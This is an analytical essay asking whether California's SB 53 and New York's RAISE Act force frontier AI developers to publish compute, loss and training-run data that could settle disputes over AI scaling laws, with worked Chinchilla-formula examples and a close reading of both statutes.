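# Do California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act produce usable data on AI scaling?

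## What a scaling dispute needs to know

A scaling law is a formula that predicts how well an AI model will perform from the resources used to train it. Researchers fit these formulas to the results of many training runs, and developers have relied on them to plan bigger, more expensive runs. People now dispute whether the next increase in computing power will improve models as much as past trends predict, or whether returns are falling faster than that. To settle the dispute, an outsider would need to know how much computing power each run used, how good the resulting model was, and what happened in the runs that went badly, but developers seldom publish any of this.

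California and New York have passed laws that require frontier AI developers to publish some information. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) became law on 29 September 2025 and took effect on 1 January 2026. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the final version of New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act on 27 March 2026, according to Infobae's *Nueva York exigirá a OpenAI y Anthropic informar en 72 horas* (2026), and it takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to National Law Review's *New York RAISE Act*. Both laws apply to "frontier developers", meaning anyone who has trained, or begun to train, a general-purpose model with more than 10^26 arithmetic operations. They place heavier duties on "large" frontier developers, whose revenue, together with that of their affiliates, exceeded $500 million in the preceding calendar year. The laws'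 stated purpose is to manage catastrophic risk. SB 53, as archived in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), defines this as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will materially contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to over $1 billion of property damage, in a single incident such as a weapons attack or a model's escape from its developer's control. The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* has the same definition. Neither legislature set out to learn whether scaling works, so anything the published documents reveal about it is incidental.

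### The dispute in late 2026

Recent evidence seems to point both ways. On 10 November 2026, Constantin (2026) reported in *Stanford AI100 report* that Stanford's hundred-year study of AI describes scaling as hitting limits. Twelve days later, OpenAI's chief scientist released figures that suggest the reverse. His *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026) gives the prediction error of OpenAI's models since GPT-3.5, all measured on one fixed sample of the company's own code. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra and Denain, 2026), written for the research organisation METR, fits a line with one bend to those figures. In that fit, the error fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 to early 2026, and by about 0.156 a year after a breakpoint in February 2026, roughly seven times as fast. Raschka (2026) takes the release as support for the view in his title, *Pre-training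 is (still) not plateauing*.

A graph of error against date can't settle the question, though, because a scaling claim concerns error against compute. Between one model and the next, OpenAI may have spent more on computing, found better methods or cleaned up its data, and any of these would lower the error. Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Calls For Common AI Safety Limits* reports that OpenAI attributes the steep fall of 2026 mainly to long-term investment in research and compute, taken together, and only partly to automation. That doesn't establish how much of the fall came from the extra compute.

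### Compute, loss and the formula that joins them

Training a language model starts with pretraining. The developer splits a very large body of text into tokens (words or pieces of words), runs them through the model, and adjusts the model's parameters, the numbers that determine its output, so that it predicts each next token better. Reinforcement learning usually comes later. The model attempts tasks, and an automatic or human grader rewards the attempts that succeed.

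Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model, counted in FLOP (floating-point operations). For pretraining, Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, used a standard approximation:

C ≈ 6 × N × D

In C ≈ 6ND, C is training compute in FLOP, N is the number of parameters and D is the number of training tokens. The six is the sum of roughly two operations per parameter to process each token and four more to calculate the correction to the parameters. The paper's own model, Chinchilla, had 70 billion parameters and trained on 1.4 trillion tokens, using about 5.9 × 10^23 FLOP. A run that just reaches the two laws' threshold of 10^26 FLOP might have 1.02 trillion parameters and 16.4 trillion tokens, and would use about 170 times Chinchilla's compute.

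Loss is a model's average error in predicting text it did not train on, so lower is better. The model gives a probability to each token that actually came next, and loss is the average of the negative logarithms of those probabilities. Perplexity, the word in Pachocki's title, is the same measure in another form, since loss is its logarithm.

Hoffmann and colleagues trained over 400 models of different sizes on different amounts of text and proposed this formula for the loss L:

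L = E + A / N^α + B / D^β

E is the loss that even an ideal predictor would have, because text is partly unpredictable. The term with N is the loss added by the model's limited size, and the term with D is the loss added by limited training. The five constants come from the fit.

The published constants were wrong. Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024), in *Chinchilla Scaling*, rebuilt part of the data and refitted the formula. They found that the fitting program had stopped too early and that the paper had rounded the constants too coarsely. Their corrected version is:

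L = 1.8172 + 482.01 / N^0.3478 + 2085.43 / D^0.3658

With C = 6ND, one can work out the split between parameters and tokens that gives the lowest loss for a given amount of compute, and then the loss itself:

| Training compute (FLOP) | Parameters | Tokens | Size penalty | Data penalty | Predicted loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10^26 | 1.02 trillion | 16.4 trillion | 0.032 | 0.031 | 1.880 |
| 10^27 | 3.31 trillion | 50.4 trillion | 0.021 | 0.020 | 1.859 |

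Increasing compute tenfold lowers the predicted loss by about 0.02. That raises the typical (geometric-mean) probability the model assigns to the correct next token from 15.3% to 15.6%.

These numbers are only illustrative. Hoffmann and colleagues compared model sizes at fixed compute budgets of up to 3 × 10^21 FLOP, and 10^26 is more than 30,000 times larger. Developers have also changed their data and model designs since 2022. *Evaluating the Robustness of Chinchilla Compute-Optimal Scaling* (2025) found the original advice on dividing compute between parameters and tokens robust, but that advice could be sound even if the predicted loss at 10^26 were wrong. In *Skaling* (2026), the Chinchilla formula fitted one large set of runs almost perfectly (R² of 0.995), yet its error was about three times as large far outside the fitted range as inside it.

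The formula already includes diminishing returns: it predicts that loss will fall by 0.032 as compute rises from 10^25 to 10^26 operations, by 0.021 over the next tenfold increase, and by 0.014 over the one after. So Naam can count diminishing returns among his reasons to doubt a runaway in AI progress, as he does in *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?*, without denying any scaling law, and Raschka can still be right that there is no plateau. They would disagree about scaling only if one of them held that loss is falling less than the formula predicts. Naam writes that "we need better data".

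The data would have to be precise enough for an outsider to tell whether returns have halved. At 10^27 FLOP, a sceptic who thinks they have halved expects a loss of 1.869, and a believer who thinks they haven't expects 1.859. Both round to 1.9, so loss reported to one decimal place is useless for this. An estimate of compute that may be wrong by a factor of three in either direction moves the prediction by 0.007 to 0.009, which is most of the 0.010 difference. The legal definition of compute adds more uncertainty because it counts fine-tuning and reinforcement learning along with pretraining. If half of a 10^26 FLOP total went into reinforcement learning, the formula would give a pretraining loss of 1.888 instead of 1.880, and someone who didn't know about the split would mistake the higher loss for a sign of weakening returns.

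The floor is uncertain too. Besiroglu and colleagues estimate its standard error at 0.03, which is larger than the effect of a tenfold increase in compute. The original constants predict a loss of 1.80 for the same 10^26 model, 0.08 below the corrected figure, although both fits are based on the same experiments. Comparing two runs that one developer measured on the same text removes some of this uncertainty, because the floor is the same for both and cancels out. Two figures from one developer are therefore more useful than one figure from each of two developers.

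A difference of 0.02 may still matter a good deal in practice. On OpenAI's code sample, GPT-3.5 had a loss of about 0.99 and GPT-4 had a loss of about 0.91. According to Pachocki, that difference of 0.08 separated fluent conversation from productive step-by-step reasoning.

### Why benchmark scores do not settle it

Scores on benchmarks, which are standard sets of test questions, are much easier to find than losses, but they can rise for reasons unrelated to the size of the training run. Hoffmann and colleagues trained Chinchilla with the same compute budget as an earlier model, Gopher, but with a quarter of the parameters and about four times the data. Chinchilla scored 67.5% on MMLU, a broad test of academic knowledge, an improvement of more than 7% over Gopher with no increase in compute. Better data can also raise scores without more compute.

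Reinforcement learning also makes it harder to tell how much of a model's improvement came from pretraining. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, points out that OpenAI's loss barely moved between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, and infers that most of the gains of 2023 to 2025 came from what developers did after pretraining. If he is right, benchmark charts from those years provide very little evidence about the returns to bigger pretraining runs. Scores also depend on inference compute, which a model uses while it answers. A model that reasons at length before replying can beat the same model answering at once, so a score means little unless one knows how much compute was used to get it.

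Benchmarks also stop measuring progress once models answer nearly every question correctly. Scores then flatten even if the models keep improving, and it is easy to mistake this for the end of scaling. Hindustan Times' *OpenAI reveals internal pretraining metrics, wants an AI speed limit* reports that Pachocki thinks the older benchmarks were largely saturated by the time GPT-4 arrived.

Loss is still only a partial measure of what a model can do. In *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026) find it plausible that later training alone could turn an existing pretrained model into a superhuman AI researcher. In that case, pretraining could yield less than expected while capabilities kept improving. Anyone claiming that "scaling has stalled" needs to specify whether they mean pretraining returns or capabilities, and loss is evidence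 only about pretraining.

### Runs that nobody outside sees

The outcome of a training run includes whether the developer finished, stopped or restarted it, whether the developer shelved or released the model, and how the result compared with the forecast. Outsiders mostly see the released models, which can bias their estimates of the scaling trend.

Suppose a developer trains four models at 10^27 FLOP. Two reach the predicted loss of about 1.86, and the other two get stuck at 1.88, no better than a good run at a tenth of the compute. The developer releases only the two good models, so to outsiders the scaling law appears to have held exactly. But across all four runs, the average gain was half of what the law predicted, and half the money bought no improvement. An investor deciding whether to pay for the next run would want the results of all four.

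Missing runs matter so much at the frontier because there are so few runs there. Hoffmann and colleagues note that the largest models can typically be trained only once, which is why they fitted their formula to hundreds of small ones. *Skaling* shows that the choice of runs can matter a lot even when none has failed. When the Chinchilla formula was fitted to an L-shaped subset of the experiments instead of the full set, its errors on far extrapolations were about four times as large.

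Direct evidence on hidden failures at the large developers is scarce. The closest example in the scaling literature comes from Besiroglu and colleagues, who recovered 245 runs and found that five had oddly high losses, in some cases up to 70% above those of models with similar compute. All five had very little training text for their size, but the reason for losses that high remained unclear. Besiroglu and colleagues disclosed that they left the five out of their main fit, and they checked that including them still did not support the original constants. Readers can dispute that exclusion because they can see the five runs, whereas outsiders don't know when a developer drops a run in private.

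The bias may not always make scaling look better than it is. A developer may shelve a model because it is too dangerous to release, in which case the missing run could be the best one. A run may also stop because of a hardware fault or a software bug, which is not evidence against any scaling formula. Researchers would therefore need to know why each run failed and its loss when it stopped, not just how many runs failed.

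### When a disclosure is usable

These difficulties suggest a test for any document a developer publishes or files. Call it usable scaling data if it meets five conditions:

1. It gives a quantity for compute, loss or run outcomes. "Significantly more compute" is not a quantity.
2. The precision of the quantity is known, and is fine enough for the claim at issue.
3. Different developers define the quantity in the same way.
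4. An outsider can check it.
5. It covers failed and abandoned runs as well as releases.

The Chinchilla correction shows why precision and checking belong on the list. Hoffmann and colleagues had not published their losses as a table, so Besiroglu and colleagues read them off the colours of the dots in a graph, to an accuracy of about 0.01, which is half the effect of a tenfold increase in compute. Rounding one exponent from 0.2849 to 0.28 had inflated the data penalty by about 13% for a typical run. The faulty constants went uncorrected for two years in a paper that many specialists had read, and outsiders found the errors only because they could reconstruct enough of the data to test the constants.

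A common definition of loss is hard to establish. Every loss that Pachocki gives is below 1, while the floor of the corrected Chinchilla formula is 1.82. These figures aren't comparable, because OpenAI's models were predicting company code and Chinchilla a general mix of text. Developers also cut text into tokens differently, which changes the average error per token. Larsen and colleagues think that a third party could fairly easily assemble a shared dataset for all the large developers, but they worry more about gaming. A model that never produced the letter Z would have infinite perplexity and might still be extremely capable, so a company forbidden to let its loss fall below a set level could make its model look worse than it is. In a dispute over scaling, a company would more likely be tempted to make its model look better, for instance by letting test text leak into the training data.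 In either case, somebody competent has to inspect the data and the training method.

OpenAI's November figures are among the best that any large developer has released, but they meet only part of the test. They are quantities, reported to about two decimal places. Hindustan Times reports that no equivalent figures are available from other laboratories and that companies usually guard such numbers as trade secrets. Outsiders cannot repeat the measurements, which were made on OpenAI's private code. The chart includes one unreleased internal model, which Cotra and Denain left out of their fit, but 13 models over four years cannot show how many other runs OpenAI started and abandoned. Pachocki also released the figures voluntarily, to win support for common limits on AI development, and a company that discloses voluntarily can stop when its results become unfavorable.

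## What the two laws require developers to publish

Both laws require developers to publish a transparency report with each new or substantially modified frontier model. Large frontier developers must also publish a frontier AI framework describing how they manage catastrophic risk across all their models. SB 53 (archived by AGORA) and its New York counterpart, *N.Y. General Business Law Section 1421* (on Public.Law), list the required contents in nearly identical wording. Neither law requires developers to disclose figures for compute, parameters, tokens or loss, or to report how a training run turned out.

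### The lists, item by item

Every frontier developer, whatever its revenue, must publish a transparency report with seven items: its website, a way to contact it, the model's release date, the languages the model supports, the kinds of output it produces (such as text or images), its intended uses, and any general restrictions on its use. A developer with revenue of $500 million or less doesn't have to publish anything else about the model. Apart from the release date, its report could be identical for a model trained with 10^26 operations and one trained with a hundred times as many.

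A large frontier developer must add summaries of the catastrophic-risk assessments conducted under its framework, their results, the extent to which third-party evaluators took part, and the other steps it took to follow the framework. These summaries might include numbers, such as the share of questions about biological weapons that a model answered correctly. But such a score is poor evidence about the returns to pretraining, and the law requires only a summary of the results.

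The framework, which only large frontier developers publish, must cover ten topics:

1. How the developer incorporates national, international and industry standards.
2. The thresholds it uses to judge whether a model's capabilities could pose a catastrophic risk.
3. The mitigations it applies after assessing a model against those thresholds.
4. How it reviews assessments and mitigations when deciding whether to deploy a model or use it extensively in-house.
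5. How it uses third parties to assess risks and mitigations.
6. When it updates the framework, and how it decides that a model has changed enough to need a new transparency report.
7. How it protects unreleased model weights from theft or tampering.
8. How it identifies and responds to critical safety incidents, such as a loss of control that injures someone.
9. The internal governance that makes sure staff follow these processes.
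10. How it manages catastrophic risk from its own internal use of its models.

The table sets all 21 items against the quantities that a scaling dispute turns on.

| Quantity | Seven basic items | Four summaries | Ten framework topics |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training compute | Absent | Absent | Absent, unless the developer chooses to define a threshold or an update rule in compute |
| Parameters | Absent | Absent | Absent; the topic on model weights concerns their security, not their number |
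| Tokens | Absent; a list of languages doesn't show how much text the developer used | Absent | Absent |
| Loss | Absent | Absent; the results concern catastrophic risk, not prediction error | Absent |
| Run outcome | A release date, for released models only | Absent | Absent; the developer describes how it decides on deployment, not how each run ended |

Compute is most likely to appear under the topics on capability thresholds and updates, because developers may define their own thresholds. For example, a developer might promise to repeat its risk tests whenever training compute has grown fourfold since the last tests. Readers would learn that the developer tracks compute and how large an increase it thinks worth checking, but not how much compute any of its models used. Because a framework consists of procedures, it can cover all ten topics in full without reporting a measurement from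 any training run.

Frameworks do leave a dated record. A large frontier developer must review its framework at least once a year and publish any material change, with a justification, within 30 days. If the developer in the example moved from a fourfold rule to a tenfold one, outsiders could see the change and the reasons given for it, which might hint at how fast the developer expects its runs to grow. But this would be evidence of the developer's plans, not the results needed to fit a scaling law.

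Neither law sets a format, a unit or a common test for the summaries, so two developers can both comply while publishing results that have no measure in common. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53* (2025), an analysis for a California hearing on 11 September 2025, says the bill prescribes no particular standards for these disclosures. Yet SB 53's findings call for "mandatory, standardized, and objective reporting", and the New York State Senate's *S. 8828*, the bill that contains the final RAISE Act, uses almost the same phrase about disclosures.

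### Where the wording differs

The two laws list the same topics for frameworks and transparency reports, but their instructions for covering those topics differ. California requires a large frontier developer to describe how it "approaches" each framework topic, while New York requires it to describe "in detail" how it "handles" each one. Lawyers tend to treat the two sets of duties as one. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California*, for example, describes the required frameworks and transparency reports as identical.

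New York's wording probably requires more detail. A company could describe its approach to thresholds by saying that it considers several indicators of a model's capability, including compute, but it would be harder to call that a detailed description of how the company handles thresholds. A regulator could reasonably ask the company with the fourfold rule whether its count of compute includes reinforcement learning, and whether it measures growth from the last model it tested or the last one it released. The answers would help researchers see whether two developers mean the same thing by compute.

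New York's phrase "in detail", however, applies only to the framework. One would expect to find a particular model's compute or loss in the transparency report, but both states use the same words for that report and neither requires detail. Within the framework, the phrase applies to how a developer describes ten listed topics, and the size of its training runs is not one of them. At most, New York's wording could plausibly lead developers that already use compute as a trigger to define it more clearly. That would benefit Californians too, since a company is unlikely to write a vague framework for one state and a detailed one for the other.

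The other difference is that SB 53 includes a sentence, absent from the RAISE Act, that a frontier developer "is encouraged, but not required" to make disclosures that match or exceed industry best practice. This is weak support for publishing scaling figures. The sentence covers the disclosures "described in this subdivision", which are the contents of the transparency report, so on a natural reading it encourages fuller answers to the listed items, not new items. The industry also seldom publishes scaling figures, so a developer that publishes no compute figure can say that it is following common practice. Developers in New York remain free to publish more than the minimum without such a sentence.

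### What a developer can leave out

Developers published long reports on their models, known as system cards or model cards, before either law existed. Both laws accept such a card as a transparency report if it contains the required items, so developers don't have to write everything twice. As a result, a compliance document may include far more than the law requires. For example, a system card could give a model's training compute to three significant figures, but the figure would be voluntary, and the developer could drop it from the next card without breaking either law. The cards don't have to mark which parts the law requires, so a reader who wants to know whether a series of figures will continue has to check each one against the statute.

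A developer may redact a document to protect its trade secrets, its cybersecurity, public safety or national security, or to comply with another law. The published version must describe the nature of the redaction and the reason for it, as far as the concerns behind the redaction allow, and the developer must keep the unredacted information for five years. If the developer in the example blacked out the word "fourfold", readers would know that something was missing and roughly why, and the developer would still have the original if a state later had grounds to ask for it.

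The redaction rules don't apply to a figure that the developer never put in the document. The laws don't require developers to publish training compute, so leaving it out isn't a redaction, and these provisions don't require the developer to notify readers or retain the figure. The same is true of detail lost when a developer condenses an assessment, because the laws require only a summary. For example, if a 90-page internal assessment includes a chart of test scores against training compute, the developer can publish a two-page summary without the chart and call that summarising. The absence of redaction notices in a system card is therefore not evidence that the developer disclosed everything.

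The ban on false statements also covers only a few subjects. No frontier developer may make a materially false or misleading statement about catastrophic risk from its models or how it manages that risk. A large frontier developer also may not make one about its implementation of, or compliance with, its framework. Both prohibitions exempt statements that were reasonable and made in good faith. Training compute and loss are not among these subjects, so a false figure for either is unlawful only if it also misleads people about one of them.

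Suppose a developer last ran its risk tests on a model trained with 1.2 × 10^26 FLOP, and its next model uses 6 × 10^26 FLOP. That is a fivefold increase, so the fourfold rule in its framework requires new tests. The developer skips them and reports 3 × 10^26 FLOP, an increase of only two and a half times. The ban would probably cover that false figure because it conceals a breach of the framework. The ban would probably not apply if the framework had no compute rule and the same figure appeared in a table of background facts.

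For someone testing a scaling law, the error is equally harmful in both cases. Under the corrected Chinchilla formula, doubling compute from 3 × 10^26 to 6 × 10^26 FLOP lowers the predicted loss by about 0.006, more than half of the 0.010 gap between a sceptic's forecast and a believer's at 10^27 FLOP. The penalties do little to make up for the narrow ban. California's maximum is $1 million per violation, according to the Office of Senate Floor Analyses' *SB 53* (2025), and New York's is $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. Although the first prohibition applies to every frontier developer, the penalty provisions in both states mention only large ones.

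### How California's list took shape

SB 53 followed SB 1047, a more ambitious bill that would have required developers to adopt safety protocols before training a frontier model and to hire outside auditors. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047 in 2024. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53* (2025), an analysis for a hearing on 16 July 2025, quotes his objection to a solution "not informed by an empirical trajectory analysis of AI systems and capabilities". Newsom then convened a working group of experts to supply a better basis for policy. One might expect a trajectory analysis to call for data on training runs, which researchers use to project AI's progress.

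The California Frontier AI Working Group published its final report, *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025), on 17 June 2025. Inside Global Tech's *California Frontier AI Working Group Issues Final Report on Frontier Model Regulation* (2025) lists risks and their mitigation, cybersecurity practices and pre-deployment assessments among the areas in which the group wanted more transparency. National Law Review also mentions the methods developers use to acquire training data. This is the closest either summary comes to a detail of training, and it concerns the source of the data, not the number of tokens. SB 53 left out data acquisition, but the Office of Senate Floor Analyses notes that a separate California law already requires developers of generative AI systems to post documentation about their training data.

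The working group considered the size of training runs as a way to decide which companies a law should cover. In a passage that the July committee analysis reproduces, Bommasani and colleagues cite the European Union's AI Act, which lets the regulator consider a model's number of parameters, dataset size, and estimated training cost or time. They also suggest that compute thresholds work best as an easy-to-apply first filter for finding companies that deserve closer scrutiny. California's drafters therefore knew that compute, parameters and data were possible measures. They used compute to define a frontier model but didn't require developers to report any of the three.

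SB 53 acquired its publication duties in July 2025, when its author announced amendments in Senator Scott Wiener's *Senator Wiener Expands AI Bill Into Landmark Transparency Measure Based on Recommendations*. He said that companies would publish their safety protocols and risk evaluations in redacted form to protect intellectual property. The July text was stricter than the law that California eventually enacted. According to the July analysis, developers would have had to:

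- describe their safety protocols "in specific detail", including how far outsiders could reproduce their risk assessments;
- publish the results of those assessments, where the final law requires summaries;
- state when and how extensively third parties had access to a model before deployment;
- explain any decision to deploy a model that posed a catastrophic risk;
- publish their assessments of risk from internal use.

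The committee said a major goal of the bill was to "increase transparency regarding the training and capabilities of foundation models", but the July draft had no item for compute, tokens, loss or unsuccessful runs. The amendments the committee proposed at that hearing concerned other matters, such as capability thresholds and whether a developer could shut its model down.

By September the bill had lost much of this. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection attributes the cuts to an effort to meet opponents' concerns. Its September analysis lists simpler disclosures, an exemption for good-faith misstatements, confidential treatment of internal-use assessments, and the removal of independent audits that would have started in 2030. The July wording on detail and reproducibility would have made published results easier to check, which is one of the conditions for usable scaling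 data. But neither version required developers to publish compute or loss figures.

### New York's abandoned compute filing

New York came closer to requiring data on compute. The original print of the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI safety and education act* (2025), dated 27 March 2025, would have required each large developer to send the attorney general, every year, the "total compute cost" of training its frontier models and an independent auditor's report. The bill defined compute cost as the developer's reasonable assessment of what the training would have cost at average US cloud-computing prices when it began.

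This figure would have been of limited use in a scaling dispute. The bill required publication of the audit report but not the compute cost, so researchers might never have seen the figure. It was also a single total for all of a developer's frontier models. If the total rose from $400 million to $1 billion between two filings, the attorney general would know that the developer had added $600 million of training, but not whether one model or three accounted for it. To convert the dollars into FLOP, an analyst would also need to know the price the developer had used and how efficiently its chips had run. The filing would not have included loss values. Still, every company the bill covered would have had to report a number based on a common method, and the final laws do not require even that.

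The compute filing was gone from the B print of the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI safety and education act* (2025) when both houses passed it in June 2025. MultiState's *New York Governor Must Decide Fate of AI Safety Bill* reports that amendments had removed two of the bill's four main requirements and kept those for safety plans and incident disclosure. The bill texts don't give a reason for dropping the filing, but they suggest that legislators had wanted it for calculating fines and no longer needed it. The original bill capped fines for breaking the transparency rules at 5% of the reported compute cost for a first violation and 15% for later ones, and SB 1047 had tied its fines to compute cost in a similar way. The version that passed set the maximums at $10 million and $30 million instead, and it no longer required the audit report that the filing would have accompanied. Legislators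 may instead have cut the filing because of general pressure to shorten the bill.

The passed version also changed the definition of compute cost, which still determined whom the law covered. The original counted compute used "in training a model", but the new text counted only "the final training run". If the filing had survived with the new definition, a developer could have left out the cost of abandoned or restarted runs, which outsiders know least about.

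Two other duties in the passed version might have helped researchers indirectly. A large developer had to keep records of its risk tests detailed enough for a third party to repeat the tests, but did not have to publish them. It had to keep these records for as long as the model was in use and for five years afterwards. Its published protocol also had to describe how it tested whether running a model with "increased computational resources" would raise the risk of serious harm. A full description might have shown how a model's abilities grow with inference compute, though not with training compute.

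Governor Hochul signed that version in December 2025 on the understanding that the legislature would revise it. Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* quotes the memorandum in which she complained that the bill imposed broad obligations "without adequate specificity". The March 2026 revision replaced the whole article with one modelled on California's law. The new article added the transparency report but dropped the duty to keep repeatable test records.

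The 2026 version of the RAISE Act also dropped a broader rule on false statements. The 2025 version prohibited a large developer from knowingly making false or materially misleading statements or omissions in any document that the transparency section required. That rule would have covered a knowingly false compute figure in a safety protocol, even if the figure had no bearing on catastrophic risk. The 2026 rule doesn't require proof that the developer knew the statement was false, but it covers only statements about catastrophic risk and the framework.

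## What the 10^26 threshold reveals about compute

Neither law requires developers to report a compute figure, but both apply only to developers whose training runs use more than 10^26 operations, counting both integer and floating-point operations, according to AGORA's copy of SB 53 and the New York State Senate's text of the final RAISE Act (S. 8828). A company that accepts that it is covered therefore gives the public, at best, a lower bound on its training compute.

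### What a covered developer has disclosed

Even the lower bound is unreliable, because the definition of a frontier developer depends partly on intentions. It includes anyone who has "initiated the training of" a frontier model and "intends to use" enough compute to pass the threshold. Suppose a company plans a run of 3 × 10^26 operations but stops at 2 × 10^25 because the loss is no longer falling. On a natural reading, the company became a frontier developer when it started the run, although it used only a fifth of the threshold and has no frontier model. An outsider who knew only that the company was covered might well assume that it had finished one. The definition also has no time limit, so a company that trained one model above the threshold in 2025 still counts as a person who "has trained" a frontier model, however small its later models are.

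It is harder still to tell whether a particular model is above the threshold. Both laws accept a system card as a transparency report, but developers can also publish cards for smaller models, and neither law requires a card to state whether its model exceeds 10^26 operations. If a company releases a large model and a cheaper version on the same day with similar cards, readers can't tell whether one or both are frontier models. A missing report is slightly more informative, because if a frontier developer deploys a new model without one, either the model is below the threshold or the developer is breaking the law.

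New York's register should provide the clearest signal. From 1 January 2027, the state must publish a list of the large frontier developers that have filed a disclosure statement, under the section of the RAISE Act reproduced in Public.Law's *N.Y. General Business Law Section 1428*. EconoTimes' *New York Attorney General Creates AI Unit to Enforce RAISE Act* (2026) reports that DIGIT, the office responsible, opened its registration portal on 10 November 2026 and that companies have until 1 January to register.

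That article and the other November coverage don't name any registrant. Bot Mutiny's *New York's AI Safety Law Makes the Biggest AI Companies Report Disasters* (2026), a blog post of 12 November, notes that neither the law nor the state's announcement identifies who has registered, and that the portal is behind a login. Infobae gives OpenAI and Anthropic as examples of companies that must register, but this is a journalist's description of whom the law covers and does not report that either company has filed.

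Once the list is published, the unexpected names will be the most useful. If it included a large phone maker that had never released a frontier model, outsiders would have good reason to think the company had at least begun a training run above 10^26 operations. This is one of the few ways either law could alert the public to a run that has produced no released model, though the list would not show how the run went.

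A company's absence from the list would be harder to interpret. The list covers only large frontier developers, so a start-up with $3 billion from investors and $50 million in revenue could train a model with 2 × 10^27 operations without belonging on it. A large developer might also fail to file. DIGIT can fine it $1,000 a day, but a year of fines would total $365,000, less than 0.1% of the revenue threshold for a large developer. The company could also face other penalties.

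The list also will not show how a developer's training runs grow. A developer must renew its statement every two years, or sooner if a frontier model changes owner or the reported information changes materially. The items the statute specifies are corporate details, so a run ten times larger than the last would not by itself require a new filing.

### What counts toward the total

Both laws count the computing used in the original training run and any the developer later uses for fine-tuning, reinforcement learning or other significant changes to an existing model. This makes it harder for a developer to stay below the threshold by splitting a large run into stages, but the laws leave it unclear whether several kinds of computing count.

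The 10^26 threshold counts every operation equally, regardless of precision, meaning how many bits are used to store each number. AI chips typically perform about twice as many 8-bit operations per second as 16-bit ones, so a cluster that can perform 8 × 10^25 operations in three months at 16 bits could perform up to 1.6 × 10^26 at 8 bits. Switching to 8 bits could therefore be enough to take a developer over the threshold. Lower precision can also make training less effective, so two developers with equal totals may not have done equally useful training.

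Some computing supports training without adjusting the model's parameters. In reinforcement learning, the model has to produce many attempts before the developer can reward the good ones. The rule includes computing "for" reinforcement learning, which most naturally covers those attempts. A developer can also pretrain a new model on synthetic text written by an existing one, but the rule doesn't mention the computing used to write that text.

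Distillation, in which a developer trains a smaller model to imitate a larger one, raises a similar problem. A student model trained with 5 × 10^25 operations might owe much of its ability to a teacher trained with 5 × 10^26. The rule does not explicitly require developers to add the teacher's compute to the student's. If a developer leaves it out, the student falls below the threshold even if its abilities are close to the teacher's.

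Abandoned attempts are just as unclear. The rule refers to "the original training run", in the singular. If a developer starts a run, finds a fault halfway through and begins again from scratch, it could argue that only the successful attempt trained the model. If it instead goes back to a saved copy from two weeks earlier, the discarded two weeks may or may not count. These choices can decide whether the law applies, as in this invented project:

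| What the developer counts | Total operations | Above 10^26? |
|---|---|---|
| Final pretraining run (7 × 10^25) and reinforcement learning (2 × 10^25) | 9 × 10^25 | No |
| The same, plus writing synthetic text (1.5 × 10^25) | 1.05 × 10^26 | Yes |
| The same, plus a discarded first attempt (2 × 10^25), but no synthetic text | 1.1 × 10^26 | Yes |
| Everything | 1.25 × 10^26 | Yes |

Such choices don't affect whether a model far above the threshold is covered, but they would matter if developers had to publish their totals, because the largest count in the table is 39% higher than the smallest.

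Work divided between companies creates another gap. Suppose one company trains an open model with 9 × 10^25 operations and another applies 2 × 10^25 operations of reinforcement learning to it. Under the counting rule, the improved model seems to be a frontier model because the total is 1.1 × 10^26. Yet a frontier developer must itself have used, or intend to use, enough compute to pass the threshold, and neither company meets that test. On that reading, a frontier model could exist without a frontier developer, and nobody would have to publish a report on it. A regulator might instead attribute the total to the second company. The two statutes don't clearly settle which reading is correct.

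Developers near the threshold will have to settle these questions for themselves. National Law Review advises companies to prepare a "coverage memorandum" that records how they classified each model and what "computing assumptions" they made. A researcher could learn from a good memorandum whether the total included failed attempts or synthetic data. But the memorandum is meant for the company's own files, and neither law requires a developer to publish or submit one.

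### Why one total would not settle the dispute

Even if these ambiguities disappeared and every developer published its exact legal total, researchers couldn't use the totals to determine whether larger pretraining runs are worthwhile, because the totals combine pretraining with reinforcement learning.

Take a developer whose first model used 2 × 10^26 operations: 1.8 × 10^26 for pretraining and 0.2 × 10^26 for reinforcement learning. Its next model uses 8 × 10^26 in total and does much better on benchmarks. The developer could have divided the new total in very different ways:

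| Second model | Pretraining | Reinforcement learning | Predicted change in pretraining loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same proportions as before | 7.2 × 10^26 | 0.8 × 10^26 | Falls from 1.874 to 1.861 |
| All extra compute in reinforcement learning | 1.8 × 10^26 | 6.2 × 10^26 | None |

The predictions come from the corrected Chinchilla formula. The published totals would be identical whether the developer kept the same proportions of pretraining and reinforcement learning or spent all the extra compute on reinforcement learning. The better scores might be evidence that larger pretraining runs still improve scores, but only in the first case, because in the second the pretraining run didn't grow.

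Publishing the loss as well wouldn't fix this. If all the extra compute had gone into reinforcement learning, readers would see compute quadruple while loss stayed at 1.874, and might conclude that scaling had failed. Separate figures for pretraining and reinforcement learning would prevent both mistakes. The developer should be able to produce them easily, since it has to add them together to apply the legal definition.

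### How wide the bound is

The laws don't require totals, so outsiders have only the lower bound, and it leaves a great deal open. Compare two models that both pass the threshold, one trained with 1.1 × 10^26 operations and the other with 5 × 10^26. If all the compute goes into pretraining, and the developer divides it between parameters and tokens in the best way, the formula predicts these losses:

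| Training compute | Predicted loss |
|---|---|
| 1.0 × 10^26 | 1.8799 |
| 1.1 × 10^26 | 1.8788 |
| 5.0 × 10^26 | 1.8643 |
| 1.0 × 10^27 | 1.8588 |

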